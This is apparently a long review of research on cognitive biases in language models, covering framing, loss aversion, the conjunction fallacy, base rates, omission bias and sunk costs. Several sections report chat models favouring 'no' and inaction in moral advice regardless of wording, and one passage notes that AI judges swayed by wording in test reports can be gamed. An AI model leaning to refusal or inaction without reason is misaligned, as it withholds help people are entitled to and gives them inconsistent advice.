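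Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, legal and career decisions, and gave the chance of a good outcome either directly ("80% chance of success") or through its complement ("20% chance of not succeeding"). The model had to recommend for or against the action, or answer "uncertain". The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Of these changes, 92% were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the wording turned negative. Direct switches between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. All seven models also rated the action as riskier, on average, under the negative wording. These models, which are at least as recent as Kraishan's, therefore still shift in the same direction as people.

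### Five vignettes per bias

Five vignettes are too few to establish that loss aversion is reversed, and another five could easily change the result. The framing result is harder to attribute to chance because its interval lies far from zero. Kraishan also thinks a random selection of vignettes would not produce the same direction of effect in all seven models, but every model answered the same vignettes, so an unusual set could have done so. The best reason to doubt that the framing result is due to chance is that Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of +0.41 for their 20 models, using a far larger set of vignettes from the same template. Five vignettes drawn from that set would be unlikely to show a reversed effect.

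### Fine-tuning that overshoots

A third possibility is that fine-tuning overcorrected the human bias and reversed it. Kraishan cites research in which human-like errors weakened between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and suggests that the trend may have continued until the errors reversed. Bini and colleagues propose that training on human feedback made newer models' preferences more human-like. Both explanations are conjectures, and they attribute opposite results to much the same cause. *CogBias*, by Huang and colleagues, cites work in which instruction-tuned models were sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss wording, which does not support overcorrection. A direct test would ask one model the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

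### A possible error of sign

A simpler explanation is that the scoring formulas subtract in opposite orders. In its usual form, the formula of Malberg and colleagues subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan's does the reverse. Kraishan took the vignettes and their direction factors, k, from the benchmark. If he used the k values unchanged, a framing effect in the human direction would come out negative.

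Suppose a model rates a project 5 out of 7 after the positive wording (the control) and 3 after the negative wording (the treatment), as a person might. With k = +1, the two formulas give:

Malberg and colleagues: (5 − 3) / 5 = +0.40

Kraishan: (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33

These are almost exactly the averages from the two studies, +0.41 and −0.336. A sign error would reconcile Kraishan's result with every other recent study here, while a real reversal would mean that seven models from four developers all rate a project much more highly when they read about its failures. The match doesn't prove an error, since the models were different and Kraishan states that positive scores mean the human direction. He has released his code and data, so anyone can settle the question by checking how k enters the calculation.

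Such an error might not affect the anchoring score, because the benchmark's general formula measures distances from a reference point, and k has a different meaning if that point is the anchor. But the negative scores for confirmation and escalation would be as doubtful as the one for framing. Until someone checks, it seems best not to treat any of these reversals as established.

The loss aversion vignettes offer a choice between a sure gain and a coin toss that either wins more than twice as much or loses an amount equal to the sure gain. The two versions differ only in which option comes first, and Malberg and colleagues define loss aversion as choosing the sure gain both times. Another problem, therefore, is that a model that consistently prefers one option scores far from zero.

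The sure gain can also be the better choice. If the sure amount is a and the toss wins m × a or loses a, the toss is worth (m − 1) × a / 2 on average. This exceeds a only if m is greater than 3, but the benchmark requires only that m be greater than 2. Kraishan suggests that the models may be maximizing expected value, but that would lead them to take the toss only in vignettes where m is greater than 3.

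### Estimating λ directly

Studies that estimate λ from many gambles give a clearer picture of loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, scattered around the neutral value of 1. Most of these models still avoided risk, usually choosing a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a λ of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3.

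Yee and Koh report λ values of 1.12 to 1.90 for four models, below their human benchmark of 2.25. The baseline prompt described an analytical investor who relies on expected values, so the models may have been following instructions. λ rose to 3.00 when the prompt described an investor who finds losses especially painful. Among the older models that Bini and colleagues tested, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer to the loss aversion question every time, while Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer in 66% of responses and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%.

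Loss aversion in models therefore looks weak and easy to change with a prompt. It does not look reversed, because that would require a λ clearly below 1, and the lowest of these estimates is 0.88. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models acquire human attitudes to risk along with the language people use to describe risky situations. If so, estimates from gambles presented without context may be of little use for predicting how a model treats risk when it advises a general or a patient.

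### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan designed his study mainly to test whether reasoning reduces these shifts, and he found no evidence that it does. He compared the size of the shifts, regardless of direction, in each reasoning model and a non-reasoning version or close relative. The reasoning models' scores were larger by 0.031 on average, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the shifts in any model either. A sign error would not affect these comparisons, but the loss aversion vignettes might, because they contribute large scores that may reflect steady preferences.

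The test also covered only a modest amount of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose reasoning grew with the limit over a wide range, from zero to an average of 620 tokens under a limit of 8,192. Its signed score and GPT-5.1's both became slightly more negative with more reasoning. If the sign is wrong, both models became slightly more human-like. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five anchoring vignettes, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and not quite significant.

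In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a large difference in how reasoning and conversational models choose between gambles. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always maximizes expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for leading conversational models. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

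Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, but they used an unusual measure, which counts a model as consistent if it picks one option among gains as often as it picks the other among losses. The classic human pattern of taking the sure thing among gains and gambling among losses would pass this test, which may be why people scored as more consistent than conversational models. The result is good evidence that reasoning models calculate expected payoffs, but much weaker evidence that they would resist the framing in the disease problem.

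The findings are consistent if reasoning helps models resist framing mainly when there is something to calculate. The framing test with two surgeons in *The Bias is in the Details* has a correct answer, and the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 were relatively resistant to it. Ratings and recommendations have no such answer, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the wording still changed about a third of the recommendations from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

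### A judge that reads "90% passed"

Suppose an AI judge rates a program from 1 to 7 after reading its test results. "90% of tests passed" and "10% of tests failed" contain the same information, so the rating should be the same. A framing score of 0.336 on Kraishan's formula would mean a difference of about two points. Reporting passes would earn the higher rating if the effect runs in the human direction, and reporting failures would if it is reversed. Either way, developers who learn which wording works can raise their ratings without improving the program.

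Framing effects do the most harm when a judge compares reports that use different wording. A program that failed 10% of its tests is better than one that passed 88%, but a judge that favors positive wording, as people do, could prefer the second. Adding points to every report that mentions failures would worsen the bias if the judge actually favored negative wording.

Removing the difference in wording is safer than correcting for it. A developer can convert every result to one format, such as "90 passed, 10 failed", before the judge sees it. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar in a smaller follow-up test by putting the probability into a standard form. The share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. Giving the model more information is less reliable. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four cards with details about the options. This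 reduced GPT-4.1's framing gap from 62 percentage points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, which may explain some of the improvement.

The framing effect is probably larger when the results being described are poor. In the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues, negative wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a 5-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. The models were rating personal decisions, not programs, but if the pattern carries over, wording will distort a judge's ratings of weak systems more than those of strong ones.

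## The conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect

People who commit the conjunction fallacy judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In base-rate neglect, they interpret evidence for something without considering how common that thing is. Questions that test for these errors are about beliefs, and Bini and colleagues found that newer models usually answer belief questions more rationally than questions about preferences.

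### The Linda problem

The standard test of the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, describes a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear protests. People often judge that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

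This can't be right, whatever Linda is like, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

P(bank teller) = P(bank teller and feminist) + P(bank teller and not feminist)

The last term can't be negative, so the probability that Linda is both a bank teller and a feminist can't exceed the probability that she is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people commit the conjunction fallacy because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller.

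The psychologist Ralph Hertwig blamed the wording instead. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" does. In 2001, he and Kahneman tested this, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, by adding the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out that reading. Their three experiments gave mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 online participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Separate groups each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one of four descriptions. They did the same for James, a rebellious college dropout whose parents were a musician and a painter.

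| Description | Linda: average estimate | James: average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Likely category (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely category (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

The Linda effect replicated: adding "and feminists" nearly doubled the estimate (d = 0.49), and the unambiguous wording made no difference. For James, the estimate for people in both categories was slightly lower than for Republicans alone, as it should be. The 2001 experiments had found a fairly large effect in the opposite direction (d = 0.62), and Chandrashekar and colleagues call the James result a likely failed replication.

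The difference between Linda and James is not very surprising. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts point out that the Linda problem was designed to produce the fallacy, and that most pairs of events do not produce it. The fallacy becomes more common as the gap between the two events' probabilities grows. In the replication, that gap was 49 points for Linda and 18 for James.

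Costello and Watts argue that random noise in people's judgments can produce the fallacy. Suppose someone believes that 10% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 9% are feminist bank tellers, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The second estimate will be higher than the first about 44% of the time, even though the person's beliefs are consistent. Such simple noise averages out in a large group, so it can't explain why the group average for Linda nearly doubled. Versions of the theory that assume more noise in judgments about combined events fit such results better.

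How often people commit the fallacy also depends on effort and incentives. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which paying people reduced the error rate from 58% to 33%. In other research, training in logic made the fallacy less common but did not eliminate it.

### Base-rate neglect and natural frequencies

The people who ignored the shares of engineers and lawyers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were neglecting base rates. Medical tests show how large the resulting error can be. Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test detects 90% of those who have it, but also gives a positive result for 10% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, a tempting answer is that they have a 90% chance of being ill. Bayes' rule gives a very different figure:

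P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 = 8.3%

The 90% is the chance that an ill person tests positive. The chance that a person who tests positive is ill is much lower, because healthy people vastly outnumber ill ones and even a modest error rate among them produces most of the positive results.

The answer is easier to see with natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 990 test positive. So of the 1,080 people who test positive, 90, or 8.3%, have the disease.

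Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people solve such problems better with natural frequencies. An-Sheng Jhang notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that this format also requires fewer calculations, so some of the benefit may come from easier arithmetic. Participants in the Linda replication made errors even though they were estimating numbers out of 100, so counting people does not always prevent errors about probability.

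### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

GPT-3, a model from 2020, made some of these errors but not all. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that it gave the wrong answer to the Linda problem. It also failed a problem about whether a small or a large hospital has more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The small one does, because small samples vary more, but GPT-3, like most people, answered that the two have about the same number. Its answer to a base-rate problem about the colour of a taxi in an accident was approximately correct.

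Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested a series of OpenAI models on related tasks. Some were cognitive reflection problems, in which the answer that comes to mind quickly is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the intuitive price for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct price is 5 cents. Others were semantic illusions, questions with a false detail that readers tend to miss. As the models grew, they made more of the intuitive errors that people make, but the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. The ChatGPT models often wrote out their reasoning, but they remained accurate when prevented from doing so.

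The conjunction fallacy persisted in ChatGPT. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), Gaurav Suri and colleagues gave ChatGPT and 20 people a choice between "an artist" and an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the more detailed description in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 10 of the 20 people. The one time ChatGPT chose "an artist", its explanation did not mention that the combination was less likely, which all ten people who chose that option recognised.

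GPT-5 did much better in a larger test. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used data from a study that asked Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. The questions covered single states and combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions. In each session, they gave the model one participant's age, gender, education and home state, and told it to answer intuitively, as if the result were unknown. GPT-5 could see only its seven most recent answers, so it usually couldn't refer back to its single-state estimates when it judged a combination.

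People rated a conjunction as more likely than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of judgments, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. In 37% of their violations, people rated the conjunction as more likely than both parts, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's violations. When people estimated Biden's and Trump's chances of winning the same state, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 25 points. GPT-5's estimates almost always added up to exactly 100%.

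The probability that at least one of two things happens (a disjunction) can't be lower than the probability of either one. GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.7% of cases, almost exactly its rate of conjunction errors, and sessions with more of one error nearly always had more of the other (a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people). Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both errors, but simple arithmetic could also explain the match. For example, Trump wins at least one of two states exactly when Biden doesn't win both. If GPT-5's probabilities for opposite outcomes always add up to 100%, each conjunction error about Biden implies a disjunction error about Trump.

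GPT-5 had learned who won the 2020 election, which might have made its answers more consistent. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 of the personas for the 2028 election, leaving the candidates unnamed. The rate of conjunction errors was even lower, at 12.9%, so having learned the 2020 result doesn't explain why GPT-5 made fewer errors than people. Still, about one error in every eight judgments is a lot for such a simple rule.

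### Jhang's tests of newer models

Jhang published hypotheses and an analysis plan in October 2026, before collecting the main data, and reported the results in November. The study covers six model configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off. Jhang ran five experiments on them, covering anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions, and the status quo and defaults. Jhang posed every question in two formats, once for a single estimate and once for five estimates with weights, to test whether considering several answers reduces bias.

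The main phase produced about 22,000 answers. A pilot determined which hypotheses each configuration could test properly, leaving 45 confirmatory tests. Eleven gave statistically reliable results, but only one effect, in the hindsight experiment, clearly exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had set in advance as important.

The base-rate experiment used 20 new scenarios with the numbers laid out in tables. Each scenario combined base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% with two levels of test accuracy, including the case worked out above. When asked for a single estimate, all six configurations had average errors below 0.03 percentage points, which left almost no room for natural frequencies to improve the answers. The pilot answers were already so accurate that Jhang dropped the formal hypotheses about base rates. Asking for five weighted estimates increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error to about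 1 percentage point.

The conjunction experiment used new character sketches. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. The model rates how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck, to belong to a birdwatching club, and to do both. It rates the three statements either in separate conversations or in one answer. The table shows the model's probability for both minus its probability for the unlikely statement (for Tomasz, driving a truck), averaged over 20 sketches. A positive number indicates the conjunction fallacy.

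| Configuration | Asked separately (points) | Asked together (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | +0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 |

Asking separately changed the results for the four commercial configurations by less than Jhang's threshold of 5 points, and on average they did not commit the fallacy either way. There could still be violations on individual sketches, so these averages are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 18.8%, which includes every violation, however small.

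gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B clearly committed the fallacy, but only when the questions were separate. Seeing the statements side by side probably makes the rule easier to notice, although Jhang cautions that asking together also lets the answers influence one another in other ways. Anyone who needs consistent probabilities for related events would do well to ask for them in one prompt.

### Base rates in stories

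Jhang later gave eight base-rate problems, written as stories, to a partly different group of models. Four of them answered without a reasoning mode. Their average errors for single estimates were 11 percentage points for Gemma-4-26B, 16 for GPT-4o-mini, 24 for Nemotron 3.5 and 26 for Qwen3-8B. The only reasoning model in the group, gpt-oss-120b, had an average error of less than 0.1 points.

Some of this difficulty came from unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 7 or 0 to 23, but Qwen3-8B did even worse on the ordinary 0 to 100 scale, with an average error of 37 points. Across all the ways of asking on that scale, 44% of its answers repeated a percentage from the story. People make the same kind of mistake when they answer 90% to the medical problem. When the numbers were in tables, the model had been off by only 0.02 points.

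The change from tables to stories may not be the only cause of this drop, because the instructions for answering also differed. In another preregistered test, Jhang compared direct estimates with step-by-step arithmetic in four models, including Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen3-8B. Their average error on base-rate problems fell from 5.05 points to 0.76 when they were prompted to work through the steps. These models can evidently do the calculation but don't always do it unprompted.

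This study did not test GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash on the story problems. The result for gpt-oss-120b suggests that they would do well, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one reasoning model and eight problems.

Using base rates about people can seem unfair. Mielnik (2026), in *Uprzedzony jak… AI?*, describes a study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji. When the models judged, for example, whether a man or a woman was more likely to be the doctor, they updated their probabilities roughly in line with Bayes' rule, as people did. But they were harsher than people toward someone else who judged a man more likely to be the doctor. People rated this person's fairness at about 3 on a 7-point scale, while GPT-4o usually gave a 2 and Claude gave the lowest possible rating. A model that uses base rates correctly may therefore still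 rate another person, or perhaps another model, as unfair for doing the same.

### Familiar and disguised problems

A model that has memorized the answer to the Linda problem may still commit the fallacy elsewhere. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model built for fast decisions, which chooses among given options and assigns them probabilities without writing out any reasoning. Jev solved the original Linda problem in all 500 runs. When the problem was edited to describe a different person but kept the same structure, Jev was wrong in all 500 runs, with an average confidence of about 95%.

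Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each one 500 times. Jev's answers were wrong 54% of the time. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, and on two its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the order of the options changed. The 54% is a rough figure because there were only 30 scenarios and they varied in language and grammatical quality, but Jev's perfect score on the famous problem was clearly a poor guide to its behaviour on others.

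Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge that memorization isn't the only possible explanation. Jev also solved all nine cognitive reflection problems in every run, including three adapted ones, so it failed to generalize only on some kinds of problem. Testing a model for one bias on new material therefore doesn't show how it would do on a similar test for another.

Disguising a problem can also make it easier. Jhang cites a 2024 study in which Milena Chadimová and colleagues replaced the words that trigger the bias in a modified Linda problem with meaningless strings, and the models violated the conjunction rule less often. Without words such as "feminist", the description has no stereotype to match, leaving only the logical structure. This suggests that the models could apply the rule but the problem's content interfered.

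Jhang's scenarios were new, which suggests that current reasoning models have improved at these judgments and not just at recalling known problems. The improvement is most convincing when the prompt supplies numbers to calculate with, and less convincing for conjunctions, where nothing in a single question signals that a rule applies. gpt-oss-120b was almost perfect on the base-rate stories but still rated combinations like Tomasz's too highly when it rated them on their own.

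### Believable but invalid arguments

Content can interfere with logic in a similar way. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, even if the conclusion doesn't follow. Consider this one:

All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore, some roses fade quickly.

Consider this argument: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. The flaw is obvious when the same form has a false conclusion: all dogs are animals, some animals lay eggs, therefore some dogs lay eggs. A good test of belief bias uses valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. If someone accepts more of the invalid arguments when their conclusions are believable, the difference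 measures the bias.

*CogBias* (Huang and colleagues) cites a 2022 study by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, which found human-like effects of content on reasoning in language models. That study predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about whether current models show these effects. The results for conjunctions suggest that researchers should look for them in unfamiliar arguments with plausible conclusions rather than in textbook syllogisms. An AI judge with this bias would be most likely to miss a faulty step in an argument whose conclusion it already rated as true.

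## Omission bias, status quo bias and sunk costs

People often leave things as they are when a change would be better. Three different biases can have this result.

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents the disease but kills 5. Parents who refuse the vaccine because it might kill their child double the child's risk of death.

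Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. Someone who inherits shares in a risky company may keep them, even though they would have bought government bonds if they had inherited cash.

The sunk cost effect is a tendency to continue with something because of what it has already cost. If finishing a project will cost a company another $1 million and bring in $800,000, finishing it loses $200,000, whether the company has already spent $10,000 or $10 million on it.

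Omission bias and status quo bias often favour the same choice, but they can conflict when doing nothing changes the situation, as when a lease ends unless the tenant renews it.

The normative standard is clearest for sunk costs. A choice should depend only on future costs and benefits, because past ones can't be changed. Whether omission bias is an error is more disputed. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, so refusing to sacrifice one person to save five is not obviously a mistake. The decision to vaccinate a child is a better test, because the same child bears the risks of both the vaccine and the disease.

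### How well the biases replicate in people

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four questions from the 1988 study that first demonstrated the bias in experiments. They tested two groups of just over 300 Americans, a year apart. Some participants saw four options described neutrally, and others saw one of the four described as the current arrangement. In three of the questions, which concerned a road safety budget, an investment and a college job, people were more likely to choose an option when it was the current one.

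The effects were moderate. For the budget, the smallest difference in the first group was slightly larger than a rise from 30% to 50%. For the investment, the differences were smaller, and two of the four were not significant.

Answers to the fourth question, about the colour of a new car, showed little or no bias. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because changing the colour takes almost no money or effort and the result is certain, while someone considering a new job can imagine the trouble of moving. If so, part of the apparent bias in answers to the other questions is a sensible response to drawbacks that the questions don't mention.

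The sunk cost effect replicated in Many Labs 1, though it was small. Neither Many Labs project tested omission bias. For vaccine questions like the one above, Zhang and Ma estimate a typical refusal rate of about 45%, but people show much less omission bias in other situations.

### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with models that either gave advice or answered as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

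In the first study, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample considered 22 realistic dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set a moral rule against the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. According to Dolan, they did so whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This matters because a model that simply followed moral rules would also appear to favour inaction if breaking them always required action.

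In the collective action problems, the models seemed more altruistic than people, but this too depended on whether altruism required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. They behaved as if they had preferences of similar strength for helping and for doing nothing, which cancelled out when helping required action and added up when it didn't.

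Some of the amplification may come from the uniformity of models' answers. If 60% of people prefer inaction, a model with an equally slight preference might choose inaction nearly every time. This would still matter to people who take its advice, but it would not mean that the model's moral preference for inaction is stronger than people's.

The second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it.

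The third study gave 491 people and the four models everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. The models also showed a strong omission bias in these dilemmas, while people did not.

Studies that ask a model only whether to act can't distinguish omission bias from a tendency to say "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Should I act?" 30% of the time and "yes" to "Should I refrain?" 40% of the time. It appears to favour inaction in 70% of cases on the first question, but in only 40% on the second. The average is 55%, so most of the apparent preference for inaction on the first question came from the wording.

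The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments, did not. The biases may therefore come from fine-tuning for chat, but not from fine-tuning in general. One plausible reason is that people who rate a chatbot's answers usually see only one wording of a question, so they can't notice that the model would contradict itself if the question were worded differently. However, this evidence comes from a single family of models.

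### Is it the word, the position or the verdict?

A model may answer "no" because it is biased toward that word, toward the option printed last, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations in ten recent models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million calls. Huang asked the models whether they approved or opposed a course of action, varied whether "yes" or "no" was printed first, and sometimes replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B.

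The basic measure is

b = p(yes) − p(no)

where p(yes) is how often the model chooses a course of action when "yes" stands for it, and p(no) is how often it chooses the same course when "no" does. A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, although Huang could not score all of its answers. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this score, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to affirm or reject what the question proposed, so moral objections do not explain most of its bias toward "no".

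GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions (−0.08). When the answers had neutral labels, A and B, it tended to affirm the question, whether that meant approving or opposing the action (+0.42). The model may have both a preference for affirming and a tendency to avoid the word "yes", which roughly cancel out in the ordinary format.

Reasoning helped in some cases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score toward zero by 0.70, and higher effort settings reduced Luna's preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. But some models barely reasoned when asked to. Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls at its low-effort setting.

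The bias toward "no" also doesn't seem to extend to every kind of question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. People tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes.

Braun's counts suggest a different conclusion. He compares how often the model answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" with how often it rejected the statement in a neutral version of the question. This is the wrong comparison, because answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the statement.

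A better check is to ask both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" and add the two percentages of "no" answers. The total should be 100% for a consistent model and higher for one that favours "no". In Braun's English data, the total is 102% for GPT-4o and between 70% and 80% for the other four models, so those four favoured "yes".

### Why did models accept the vaccine?

Zhang and Ma found almost no omission bias when models answered the vaccine question as simulated individuals. Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma-4-31B-it each refused the vaccine in 0.2% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 5.3%, and two versions of DeepSeek V3 in 1.3% and 9.4%. These rates are far below the roughly 45% typical of people.

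The study tested none of the models that Cheung and colleagues used, so differences between models could explain the conflicting results. Models do differ in how readily they recommend action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in the trolley problem in 41.5% of 1,000 answers, while the reasoning model o1-mini did so in 99.2%. When saving the five people required pushing a man off a footbridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. Both questions asked whether to act, so a bias toward answering "no" may account for some of GPT-4o's reluctance.

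Still, five models from four developers accepted the vaccine, and four models from three developers favoured inaction in the moral dilemmas. The two teams' choice of models is therefore unlikely to explain the different results.

The difference in topic seems a more likely explanation. Recent models are good at calculations like the one that answers the vaccine question. Calculation can't settle a dilemma about assisted suicide, so a general preference for caution can affect the answer more.

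Safety training on medical advice could have the same effect, since developers have good reason to discourage models from arguing against vaccination. The available results can't separate this explanation from the arithmetic, but researchers could test it by keeping the numbers and replacing the vaccine with something unfamiliar, such as a protective treatment for an invented hazard. If refusals rose sharply, the low rates probably depended on what the models had learned about vaccines. Researchers could also describe a vaccine that kills more people than the disease. A model that still recommended it would be responding to the topic and ignoring the risks.

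For now, the vaccine result shows that models don't have a uniform omission bias, but we can infer little from it about how they would behave in a dilemma whose answer can't be calculated.

### Conflicting results on the status quo

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* describes two earlier studies with opposite results. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested preferred change on average, while those in John Horton's 2023 experiments preferred the status quo. Jhang points out that prompts in this area often combine several cues. The same option may be the current one, already filled in, and described in wording that hints someone recommends it.

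Jhang therefore tested these separately, using 32 everyday decisions between two options. The model estimated the probability that one option was better for the person in the story. In one condition, the prompt called an option the status quo but said the label was assigned at random. In another, it said a default was set at random. In a third, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option. Switching was free in every condition.

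Each label's effect was the model's estimate when one option had the label minus its estimate when the other option had it. The status quo and default labels had no confirmed effect, but the adviser's recommendation shifted estimates by more than 5 percentage points in every configuration.

These results suggest that models respond to what a status quo usually implies, for example, that someone chose it for a reason. They also fit the human results for the car, where switching was nearly free and the bias mostly disappeared. But Jhang did not show that the effects were zero, and the models were judging what was best for someone else rather than choosing for themselves.

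Defaults may matter more when a model acts for a user. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) tested leading models on a task adapted from research on human decisions and found that they were sensitive to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default. Results from stories with random labels therefore don't establish that an agent will ignore the defaults on a website.

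### Sunk costs

The newest evidence suggests that most models don't share the human sunk cost effect. In Zhang and Ma's study, the effect was reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash. Kraishan's slightly negative score for escalation of commitment, a closely related bias, would be consistent with this if its sign is correct.

A reversal, in which mentioning a large past expense makes models quicker to recommend giving up, could mean that they have learned to overapply the standard warning about sunk costs. This would also be a mistake if the expense has no bearing on the project's prospects. But sometimes the expense is relevant, because a project that has used up its budget and still doesn't work is probably harder than anyone expected, which is a good reason to expect further trouble.

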